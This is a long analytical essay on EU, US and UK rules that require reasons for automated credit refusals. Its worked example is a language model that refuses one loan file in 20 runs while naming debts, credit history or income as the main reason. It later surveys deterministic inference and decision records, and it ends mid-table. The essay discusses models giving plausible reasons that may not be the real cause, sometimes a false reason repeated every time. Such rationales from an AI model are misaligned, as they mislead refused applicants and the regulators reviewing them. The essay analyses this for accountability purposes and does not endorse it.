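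Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. The GDPR usually provides that right for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most where a person decides with a model's help.

The date from which the right applies is less clear. Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. EU legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. The postponement, as the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, covered the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of their providers and users. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it is already in force.

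But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a credit or hiring system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none before then. This seems the more natural reading, since legislators are unlikely to have wanted to give people rights over a category that doesn't exist yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them is also postponed, so many would not know they had anything to ask about. Someone turned down by a bank before December 2027 would do better to rely on other laws.

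### Consumer loans since 20 November 2026

One of those laws is the Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most personal loans but not mortgages. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of someone's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

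This helps a refused borrower more than the GDPR does, in two ways. The duty to explain applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so the lender can't avoid it by adding an employee at the end. The lender must also provide the explanation even if another company supplied the score or the model.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which can be late. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt theirs, but the German bill was still in parliament the following April. Germany used the same bill to add a provision on scoring, section 37a, to its data protection act in response to the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. According to Hubrig, the provision takes effect on 20 November 2026.

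The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the draft banned the use of address data without exception and would not create the legal certainty it promised. Such a ban would also give lenders an incentive to leave postcodes out of their explanations, because a lender that truthfully attributed a refusal to a postcode would be admitting that it had broken the law.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. Under the new wording, a bank could rely on the exception for contracts even if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would make it easier to automate refusals, but would leave the right to meaningful information in Article 15(1)(h) unchanged.

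### Stability in the legal texts

The laws overlap, but they differ in which decisions they cover and in what the organisation has to explain:

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
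| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit, where the assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effect of the processing |

All three provisions require an explanation that people can understand. It must also be specific, since each law ties it to a particular decision or assessment. The requirement to describe what actually happened is clearest in a CJEU judgment on the GDPR, which repeatedly uses the word "actually". The judgment also makes the ability to contest a decision the main purpose of the right to an explanation. The directive has a similar aim, because it pairs the explanation with a right to a review.

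None of these provisions requires an organisation to give the same reasons if someone asks twice. The Vienna court came closest to the idea when it wanted CK to be able to verify the "consistency and accuracy" of the company's information, but the European judges did not adopt that wording. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but only in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model that refused the same applicant 20 times out of 20 could meet that requirement while giving three different main reasons.

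In court, changing reasons would matter mostly as evidence. An applicant who received two letters giving different main reasons for the same refusal could argue that at least one letter does not describe what the bank actually applied, and ask the judge to make the bank show which one.

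## What must a refusal notice say in the United States and Britain?

In the European Union, refused applicants usually have to ask for an explanation. In the United States, a lender must send applicants its reasons for refusing them, or tell them they can ask for the reasons, within 30 days of receiving a complete loan application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. The letter, which lenders call an adverse action notice, is meant to expose discrimination, help people improve their credit and let them correct a lender's mistakes.

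### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B and its official commentary. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary sets no number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a credit scoring system produced the refusal, the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car.

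A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A bank could therefore write "debt ratio" without giving the limit or explaining what would have changed the decision. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a lender can't just cite its internal policy or a failed score. "Our AI system recommended refusal" would presumably be inadequate for the same reason.

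Some or all of the 20 loan letters could break these rules. If debts, credit history and income were all principal reasons, a letter that names only one is incomplete, and there is room for all three. If income had no effect, the four letters that give it as a reason are inaccurate. In that case, listing every reason the model has given would put the false reason in all 20.

A lender can also send the refusal without reasons and tell the applicant they have a right to request them (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. If a bank waited for the request before asking its model for reasons, it could be asking almost 90 days after the refusal. It would then have little basis for calling those reasons the factors "actually considered".

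### Rules written for scorecards and loan officers

Regulation B divides ways of assessing credit applicants into two kinds. A credit scoring system must be based on data about good and bad borrowers and validated with accepted statistical methods. Anything else is a judgmental system. A general-purpose language model that reads a file and writes "refuse" is probably a judgmental system, since nobody developed it by comparing good and bad borrowers.

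Under the commentary on judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If no person made the decision, the natural reading is that the model takes the loan officer's place. "Reviewed" is then a weak test, because a model processes every token in the file, including facts that have no effect on its answer. The requirement that the reasons be the principal ones is stricter.

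For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of selecting reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The two comparisons can produce different lists for the same person, so Regulation B allows some disagreement about which reasons matter most. But a lender that keeps to one method and one set of averages will get the same list every time. A language model, by contrast, may give different leading reasons for the same file, and some of its lists might match neither comparison.

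Many banks would combine the two kinds of system, for example by scoring every application and sending only the borderline ones to a language model. If the model refuses a borderline applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. If an applicant clearly passed the scoring stage but was refused at the second, the reasons must come only from the second stage. If a fixed rule, such as one against lending to minors, led to an automatic refusal, the notice must name the specific factor that triggered it.

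### What the credit-reporting law adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on the applicant. The lender must disclose that it used a report and name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. The FCRA requires the lender to list these factors in order of importance, while Regulation B sets no order for the lender's own reasons.

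The key factors in a credit score can't replace the lender's reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose late payments lowered an applicant's credit score, but the bank's language model refused the loan because of irregular income. The letter must then give the late payments as a key factor in the score and the irregular income as the reason for the refusal. The key factors come from the credit bureau's formula and should be the same if someone calculates them again from the same data, but the lender's reasons may change if the model is run again.

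The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report must tell them about the report and their right to dispute it, but the Act doesn't require the employer to explain how it weighed the report against the rest of the application.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are statements addressed to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), barred lenders from using complex algorithms if they could not then give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that this included "black-box" models that the lender itself can't interpret. By that standard, a bank that can't find out which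 of three grounds led its language model to refuse a loan shouldn't let the model make the decision.

Under Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (2024), a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason in the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms and that reason isn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to name the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of cutting credit limits partly because customers had used their cards at pawn shops and nightclubs.

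This matters for any bank that makes a language model choose its reasons from a fixed list of codes. The codes would probably make the reasons look more stable, but the model might be choosing the nearest code each time because the real reason isn't listed.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only when that was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars in 2026. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, mentions a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. That number may be a slip for 2022-03, so it is weak evidence that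 the CFPB has changed course.

The withdrawal changed less than it might seem to. As the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains, circulars never impose legal requirements. Most of what these two contained follows from rules that the CFPB left in place:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give the specific, principal reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
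| Describe only factors actually considered or scored | Official commentary | In force |
| Don't just tick the closest reason on the sample form | Appendix C to Regulation B | In force |
| A complex algorithm is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Examples about professions and shopping | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

Regulation B has no exception for complex algorithms, so a court could reach the 2022 circular's main conclusion from the regulation alone. The examples are harder to derive from the regulation, because lawyers can disagree about how specific a reason must be. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. Applicants can also sue under ECOA themselves, which matters more now that the CFPB is enforcing less.

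The CFPB has also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others. A lender whose model refuses people by postcode may therefore face less legal risk under Regulation B if this happens to exclude more applicants from one ethnic group. But if the postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must still include it in the notice.

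### California and Colorado

Two states have rules that also cover jobs, housing, education and healthcare. California's privacy regulator adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. A person can then ask a business to explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in its decision.

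The California rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if an employee understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. They will also help few people refused a bank loan, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy and credit-reporting laws. Colorado's law covers some data that is exempt in California (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

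Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The new law also covers insurance and public benefits. It applies when a system's output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor, even if a person makes the final decision. But it excludes merely communicating a decision, so it probably wouldn't cover a language model that only writes the letter about another system's refusal.

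Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The person can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

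The new law doesn't expressly require the notice to give the principal reasons, which the 2024 law would have required. A bank could describe its language model's role accurately ("the system recommended refusal and a loan officer agreed") without mentioning debts. The human reviewer, though, must have access to "the principal factors used to generate the output". The legislature left the details of the notice to the state's attorney general, whose August draft rules covered its content, according to Byte Back (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted its rules. The rules extend to decisions about existing loans and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

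The gap matters less for refused borrowers in Colorado because Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons. A lender can combine the two notices in one letter if the letter meets both sets of requirements. Rejected job applicants have no such federal right to reasons, so the state rules matter more to them.

Colorado's law is unusual in dealing directly with model updates. Developers must notify their customers about any new version that is likely to materially affect the system's output, and both must keep records, which may include version numbers, for three years. But a company that supplies a general-purpose language model may owe no notice if it didn't market or license the model for such decisions. The organisation has to pass on a version number only if one exists and the developer has supplied it. If a bank knows its model only by an alias, the applicant may learn little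 from the name.

### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force in February 2026. British organisations now have more freedom than those in the EU to fully automate significant decisions, but strict limits remain on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

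In return, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so, as in the EU, a loan officer's routine approval doesn't remove them. The Act doesn't specify whether "information about the decision" includes the reasons.

British law also still gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court interpreted the same words in the case about CK's phone contract, described in the previous section. British courts don't have to follow that 2025 judgment, but they may take it into account. It would be odd if they required much less, since British law also gives people the right to contest the decision.

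The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has been revising its guidance on automated decisions because of the Act. In 2020 it published a detailed guide to explanations, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with help from the Alan Turing Institute. The guide distinguishes explanations of how an organisation designed and runs a system from explanations of a particular result. It lists six kinds of explanation, including the "rationale", which gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language. The guide isn't binding, and it predates the use of language models to write refusal letters.

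British law has no general equivalent of the American list of reasons. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency must tell the applicant so and identify the agency, much as the FCRA requires. The applicant will often have to ask why the lender itself refused.

### Short lists and accounts of the logic

These laws require two main forms of explanation, a short list of reasons and an account of how the system reached its result:

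| Law | When the person gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | With the refusal, or later on request | The principal reasons |
| California | On request | The logic, and how the business used the output |
| Colorado | Within 30 days, with more on request | The system's role, then its version and data sources |
| UK GDPR | Partly on request | Information about the decision and the logic involved |

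A short list of reasons is more likely to vary between runs than an account of the logic, because a person or program has to choose what goes on it. Suppose a file supports six grounds for refusal and the language model picks four of them, with every combination equally likely. There are 15 possible lists, so two runs would match only about 7 per cent of the time. An account of the logic could mention all six grounds as things the system considers. The bank can also write the general part of that account once for each model version, have staff check it and send the same text to everyone. The part about the individual applicant can still vary if a language model writes it.

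An account of the system's logic may become wrong as soon as the bank updates the model. A list of reasons that was accurate when the bank sent it stays accurate, because it describes a past decision. If someone asks about an old refusal, the bank needs an account of the version that made the decision. British applicants can ask for as long as the bank holds their data, which may be years.

American lenders lose much of this advantage if they produce their reasons only when an applicant asks for them. If a bank used its model for the ten and a half months estimated earlier and refused someone at a random point in that period, there would be a 28 per cent chance that the provider would withdraw the model within 90 days of the refusal. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application and any statement of reasons for 25 months, but not the model.

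## Can any one explanation satisfy these duties?

No court appears to have ruled on a language model that repeats its decision but changes its reasons, so we can only infer how these laws apply to the loan letters. A single true explanation could probably satisfy one of the laws, but it is less likely to satisfy all of them. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of people who manage others' interests, and found that each needs explanations with different properties. They also found that existing methods didn't fully provide those properties, and were especially weak on correctness and on estimating how much confidence an explanation deserves.

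### Three ways to produce the letter

Suppose the first of the 20 runs made the decision, and the bank did the other 19 afterwards as a check. The bank could send the applicant the reasons from that first run. It could also wait for a complaint and then ask the same model version for reasons, or ask a newer version. The table gives a likely assessment of each choice, though none of it is settled law:

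| Requirement | Reasons from the deciding run | Later reasons, same version | Later reasons, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant can understand it | Met | Met | Met |
| It concerns this decision | Met | Doubtful | Probably not met |
| It describes what the bank actually applied | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not met |
| It gives all the principal reasons (US) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not met |

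Reasons from the run that made the decision were at least written alongside it, but a stored record proves only that the model wrote them, not that they led to the refusal. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) makes a related argument about legal work, that invented content makes it unreliable to trace how a system reached its output. That first run may also have named only the debts when the credit history mattered as much, which would leave a notice under American law incomplete.

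The bank has a reasonable argument for sending reasons that the same version of the model generates later. The European court asked for the "procedure and principles" applied to the person's data, and principles are more general than one run. If the version, the lending policy and the file haven't changed, a later run could describe those principles correctly. But the later run starts from the refusal and may only write a plausible defence of it.

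But while the old version is still available, the bank can test what either letter claims. A later letter that the bank has checked by changing the facts in the file would have better support than an unchecked reason given at the time of the decision. As in CK's case, the bank may also have to explain any difference between the two letters.

The bank can't use a new version to find out what the old one did, but it could have the new version put the stored reasons into plainer language. The applicant would still get the reasons given at the time of the decision, and the bank would only have to check that the rewording hadn't changed them. The bank could also have the new version assess the application afresh. Some applicants would prefer that to any explanation, since it might get them the loan, but it wouldn't help someone who suspects that the first decision was discriminatory and wants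 to know what led to it.

### One explanation that is true of its run

On the simplest view, one explanation is enough if it is true of the run that produced the decision. The laws tie the explanation to a particular decision, and the other 19 runs were not used to make it. A loan officer who refuses an application because of the applicant's debts doesn't have to add that a colleague would have cited the credit history. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), gives this view some support by arguing that an algorithm's complexity doesn't automatically rule out a meaningful explanation.

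The difficulty is establishing that the explanation is true. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. They studied conventional models that use tables of facts. With a common type of model, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

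In their most striking example, they used a medical dataset to train two classifiers of the same kind. One learned to diagnose breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, while the other was trained on random labels and so could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, which shows that an explanation can look sensible even when the model's predictions are useless.

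Some explanations are still better than others. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanation methods can identify some of the contributing factors. A letter is therefore safer if it claims less. The bank can test whether the debts counted against the applicant, but there may be no single main ground. The American rule may be easier to satisfy here, because it requires principal reasons, in the plural.

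Bordt and colleagues also make an argument about incentives. Engineers debugging a model want to know what it really does, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather have an explanation that the applicant can't contest. People have a reason to explain themselves accurately because we stop trusting those who repeatedly do it badly, but a refused applicant usually gets only one letter, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern of bad explanations.

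### Reasons that another run would replace

On a stricter view, reasons don't describe the logic actually applied if another run would have given different ones, because a principle should apply each time the same file is processed. If only 9 of 20 letters for the same file put the debts first, the applicant seems to be learning which words the software happened to produce.

This is convincing if the bank asked the model for its decision before the explanation and the letters give conflicting main reasons. It is less convincing if each letter accurately describes part of a stable logic, or if the model reasoned before deciding, since the decision in each run may then have had a different cause.

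The stricter view also accepts any false reason that the model gives every time. Inconsistent reasons justify testing the model, but they don't show whether a particular letter is true.

### Telling the applicant about the other runs

A third view is that an honest letter would describe the variation. It might say that the system refused the application in all 20 runs, and gave the debts as the main reason in 9, the credit history in 7 and the income in 4. If the software picks words at random, chance is part of the procedure, and giving one reason without qualification makes it look more settled than it is. The Consumer Credit Directive may support this view, because it requires lenders to explain the risks of automated processing, and unstable reasons are arguably one of them. Reporting the variation would also partly provide the confidence estimates that Fresz and colleagues found lacking.

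The main problem is that 9 out of 20 measures how often the model wrote a reason, not how much that reason mattered. Many readers would probably think the debts accounted for 45 per cent of the refusal. And if one run produced the decision, the other 19 are evidence about the model but not part of the procedure the bank applied.

Test results would be more useful. Suppose the model still refuses the application in all 20 runs when the bank lowers only the debts in the file, but approves it in 18 of 20 when the bank also improves the credit history. The applicant could learn from these results what mattered and how reliably. A full set would be too long for most letters, but a court or regulator could use it.

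### Not letting the model decide alone

The most demanding view is that a bank shouldn't let a model decide alone if the bank can't establish the model's reasons. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone using a black-box model has considerable discretion over how to explain it. If society won't allow that discretion, they think the only solution is to forbid such models and use ones that people can interpret, or that designers have constrained in some other way.

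*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that automated systems may be unable to give people what they want from such a right. *An uninterpretable right* calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading, because legal explanations presuppose understandable causes and a justification, which most machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide. *Enabling contestation*, which deals with AI in the courts, treats explanation as a design requirement as well as a procedure to follow after a decision.

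European law doesn't go this far, but it may have much the same effect in some cases. If a bank can't find out what its model applied in reaching a decision, it can't meet its duty to explain that decision, and its only lawful option may be to stop using the model for such decisions.

For ordinary loan files, a ban might do little harm. In the LendingClub comparison described earlier, a conventional credit model ranked borrowers better than any of the language models. A ban could do more harm for files with a lot of written material, such as business plans. Adding a loan officer helps if the officer reaches a decision independently and can explain it, but much less if the officer just reads the model's paragraph about debts and finds it persuasive.

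### Do people give better reasons?

People often misreport their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

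In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

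The law nevertheless accepts reasons from loan officers, officials and judges. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommends holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation for now.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, develops the comparison with judges. A judge has to justify the result using the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during a hearing. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to do more than cite the score. A list of weights or formulas formally meets the duty but gives the applicant nothing to act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

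Górski's standard would remove much of the difficulty caused by changing reasons. The bank could check a justification against the file and its lending policy, then stand by it. A language model could draft the justification, though Górski warns that such models present false information as fact and suggests supporting them with a layer of logical rules.

But a good justification can hide the real cause. A letter citing heavy debts could justify a refusal even if the model had refused because of the postcode. The letter would not describe what the bank "actually applied", as the European court requires, or the factors "actually considered", as the American rules require. Justification is a useful addition to these duties, but it can't replace them.

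The comparison with people is partly right. A refused applicant can't look inside a loan officer's head or a model, but can challenge the stated grounds in either case. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, note that public authorities in Europe must give all the factual and legal grounds for an administrative decision, so that the person can act on it and a court can review it. If a benefits office refused a claim on three grounds and named only one, its letter would fail to meet this duty whether an official or a model had written it.

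The comparison with a human official also fails in other respects. An official can answer questions about their reasons, and their superiors can hold them to those reasons in the next case. A model has no memory of its last run unless someone puts the record into the prompt. A fault in a widely used model could also affect tens of thousands of cases, whereas an official's hidden prejudice affects only the cases that official handles.

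The most important difference is that a bank can test a model far more thoroughly than a person. It can submit the same file 20 times with one postcode and 20 times with another, and the earlier runs won't affect the later ones. Psychologists had to use identical stockings and conjuring tricks to test people's reasons, and they learned much less. We accept unchecked reasons from loan officers partly because we have no good way to check them. That excuse is much weaker when a bank can rerun its model, so the law could reasonably require more of a model's reasons than of a person's.

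### What readers can do with an explanation

An explanation could formally meet every requirement and still be useless to the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts examined several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues couldn't say that any one method satisfied the GDPR. The experts' judgements depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

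The researchers collected only nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, so the study is better evidence of what lawyers look for than of how common each opinion is. The experts also didn't assess letters written by a language model. Such letters would be easier to read than SHAP values, but that wouldn't make them more complete.

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested in a much larger experiment whether ordinary people can use explanations to spot mistakes. Each of 8,860 adults judged five invented credit applications, imagining that they were the applicant and assuming that the facts in the applicant's profile were correct. They either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision, and earned money for right answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect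 data, and others because its logic was flawed.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation. The first described all the data available to the algorithm, and the second named only the factors that mattered to its decisions. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. Describing all the data worked best on average. It helped people notice flawed logic, such as a relevant fact being left out of the decision, but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they judged them less well.

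Belton and colleagues suggest two possible causes. More information may make the error harder to notice, or a detailed rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule rather than whether the rule was sensible. The applications were hypothetical and the algorithm was simple, so real borrowers might do better or worse. Still, the result is a reason to test a letter on readers before adding the details of 20 runs to it. It also suggests that the best explanation for finding one kind of mistake may not be the best for finding another.

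The task was to find mistakes in the decision. Finding a false reason in a fluent letter explaining the decision is probably harder. An applicant with heavy debts has no reason to doubt a letter that attributes the decision to those debts, and has no second letter to compare it with.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain why even an accurate explanation may not be enough to overturn a decision. Suppose the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have made approval more likely. This shows that the model is wrong somewhere among similar applications, but not that it is wrong about this one.

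They identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The evidence may show that the bank used incorrect facts about the applicant, that it overlooked a fact that would have changed the result, or that equally good models disagree about the applicant. An applicant can argue either of the first two points without knowing which reason determined the model's decision, but needs to know what data the bank used. A letter that lists this data may therefore help an applicant contest a refusal more than one that gives only a main reason.

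### When the decision changes as well

In a borderline case, the model might refuse the application in 14 of 20 runs and approve it in the other 6. The facts in the file then can't fully explain the refusal, because the same facts also led to approvals. The applicant's debts may have made a refusal more likely, but a letter that cites only the debts leaves out the role of chance. The European court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Here, a truthful answer would also have to include that another run on the same data might have ended in approval.

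Freiesleben and colleagues' third kind of evidence fits this situation well. It consists of conflicting predictions from different models that data and theory support equally. Two runs of one model version seem an even clearer case, since they share the same training and test results. If one run refuses the loan and another approves it, the bank has no obvious reason to trust the refusal more.

Every lender accepts some mistakes, but that doesn't justify the bank letting a result depend on which word its software picks. In Freiesleben and colleagues' account, a lender sets a threshold, such as a 90 per cent chance of repayment, knowing that some of the people it refuses would have repaid. In doing so, it accepts only uncertainty about what the applicant will do.

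A better reply is that the split of 14 refusals to 6 approvals is informative, and the bank can reasonably go with the majority. That works if the bank runs every application many times and counts the results. If it ran this one only once, the decision was in effect random, with a 30 per cent chance of approval. One approval in 20 runs would be a much weaker ground for complaint than six, and it is unclear how many would be enough to justify one.

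Applicants may struggle to find out that the decision varies. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence, but none of the provisions discussed earlier clearly obliges a bank to make extra runs. An American lender could probably give its reasons for a refusal without mentioning that other runs ended in approval, because chance isn't a factor it "considered". The AI Act's duty of consistent performance could cover decisions that change between runs, though it doesn't cover changing reasons. Legislators have postponed that duty to December 2027.

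An applicant in this position would benefit more from a new decision by someone with the authority to approve the loan than from a better letter. In the EU, most refused borrowers can ask for such a review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

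## What can an organisation do to give reasons that hold?

The reasons in the bank's letters may vary between runs, leave out grounds that mattered or include grounds that didn't, and the model may become unavailable before anyone can check them. Most remedies fix only one or two of these four problems, and some make another harder to notice.

### Making the model repeat itself

To get the same letter every time, a bank has to fix the model version, the starting value of the random number generator and the order in which the server adds up its numbers. The order is the hardest to fix, because it normally depends on how busy the server is. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

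Software that keeps the order fixed is slower, because it can't switch to the fastest method for each load. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, measured the slowdown in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its deterministic mode took 34 per cent longer on average, compared with 61.5 per cent longer for the Thinking Machines code it built on. With a fixed starting value, the output also repeats exactly at temperatures above zero. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

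The slowdown can be much greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's output per second fell by 56 per cent when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 per cent.

Newer designs add less delay. *LLM-42* proposes a system that writes text at normal speed and then, only for requests that must be repeatable, checks it and redoes parts where necessary, as Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Xin and colleagues keep the fast methods and fix in advance which one the server will use. Each token then took 4 to 17 per cent longer than normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long in the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program.

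Even at the worst of these figures, a letter that now takes five seconds would take less than a minute, which a bank could easily accept. The bank would also need control of the server, which is a larger obstacle because customers who rent a model over the internet seldom have it. The bank could run an open model on its own machines, which would also prevent a provider from withdrawing the model.

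The built-in deterministic modes don't always work, either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SGLang and vLLM calculated exactly the same token scores when the load and other conditions changed. Three of the four deterministic setups passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every type of test with Gemma 3 4B. The differences in scores were tiny, and such differences often leave the text unchanged. The researchers' own program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it was slower than the ordinary modes. Because the built-in modes' results vary by model, a bank should test repeatability on the model it uses.

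Even perfect repeatability would not make a reason true. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. In the loan example, irregular income was the leading reason in 4 of 20 letters. If the bank picked one starting value at random and reused it, there would be a one in five chance that every letter gave that reason. If income had nothing to do with the refusal, the applicant would then get the same false reason however often they asked. The bank would also lose the variation that might have prompted it to investigate.

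### Keeping a record of the decision

Ku and Siddiqui propose that an organisation store a package of evidence with each decision, in case someone asks about the decision after the model is gone. For a loan, the package would include the application, the prompt, the lending policy, the model version and settings, the decision and the unedited output. A digital fingerprint would reveal later changes to the record. The package would also list untested questions that nobody could answer once the model was gone.

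Each part of the package supports a different claim:

| What the bank stores | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
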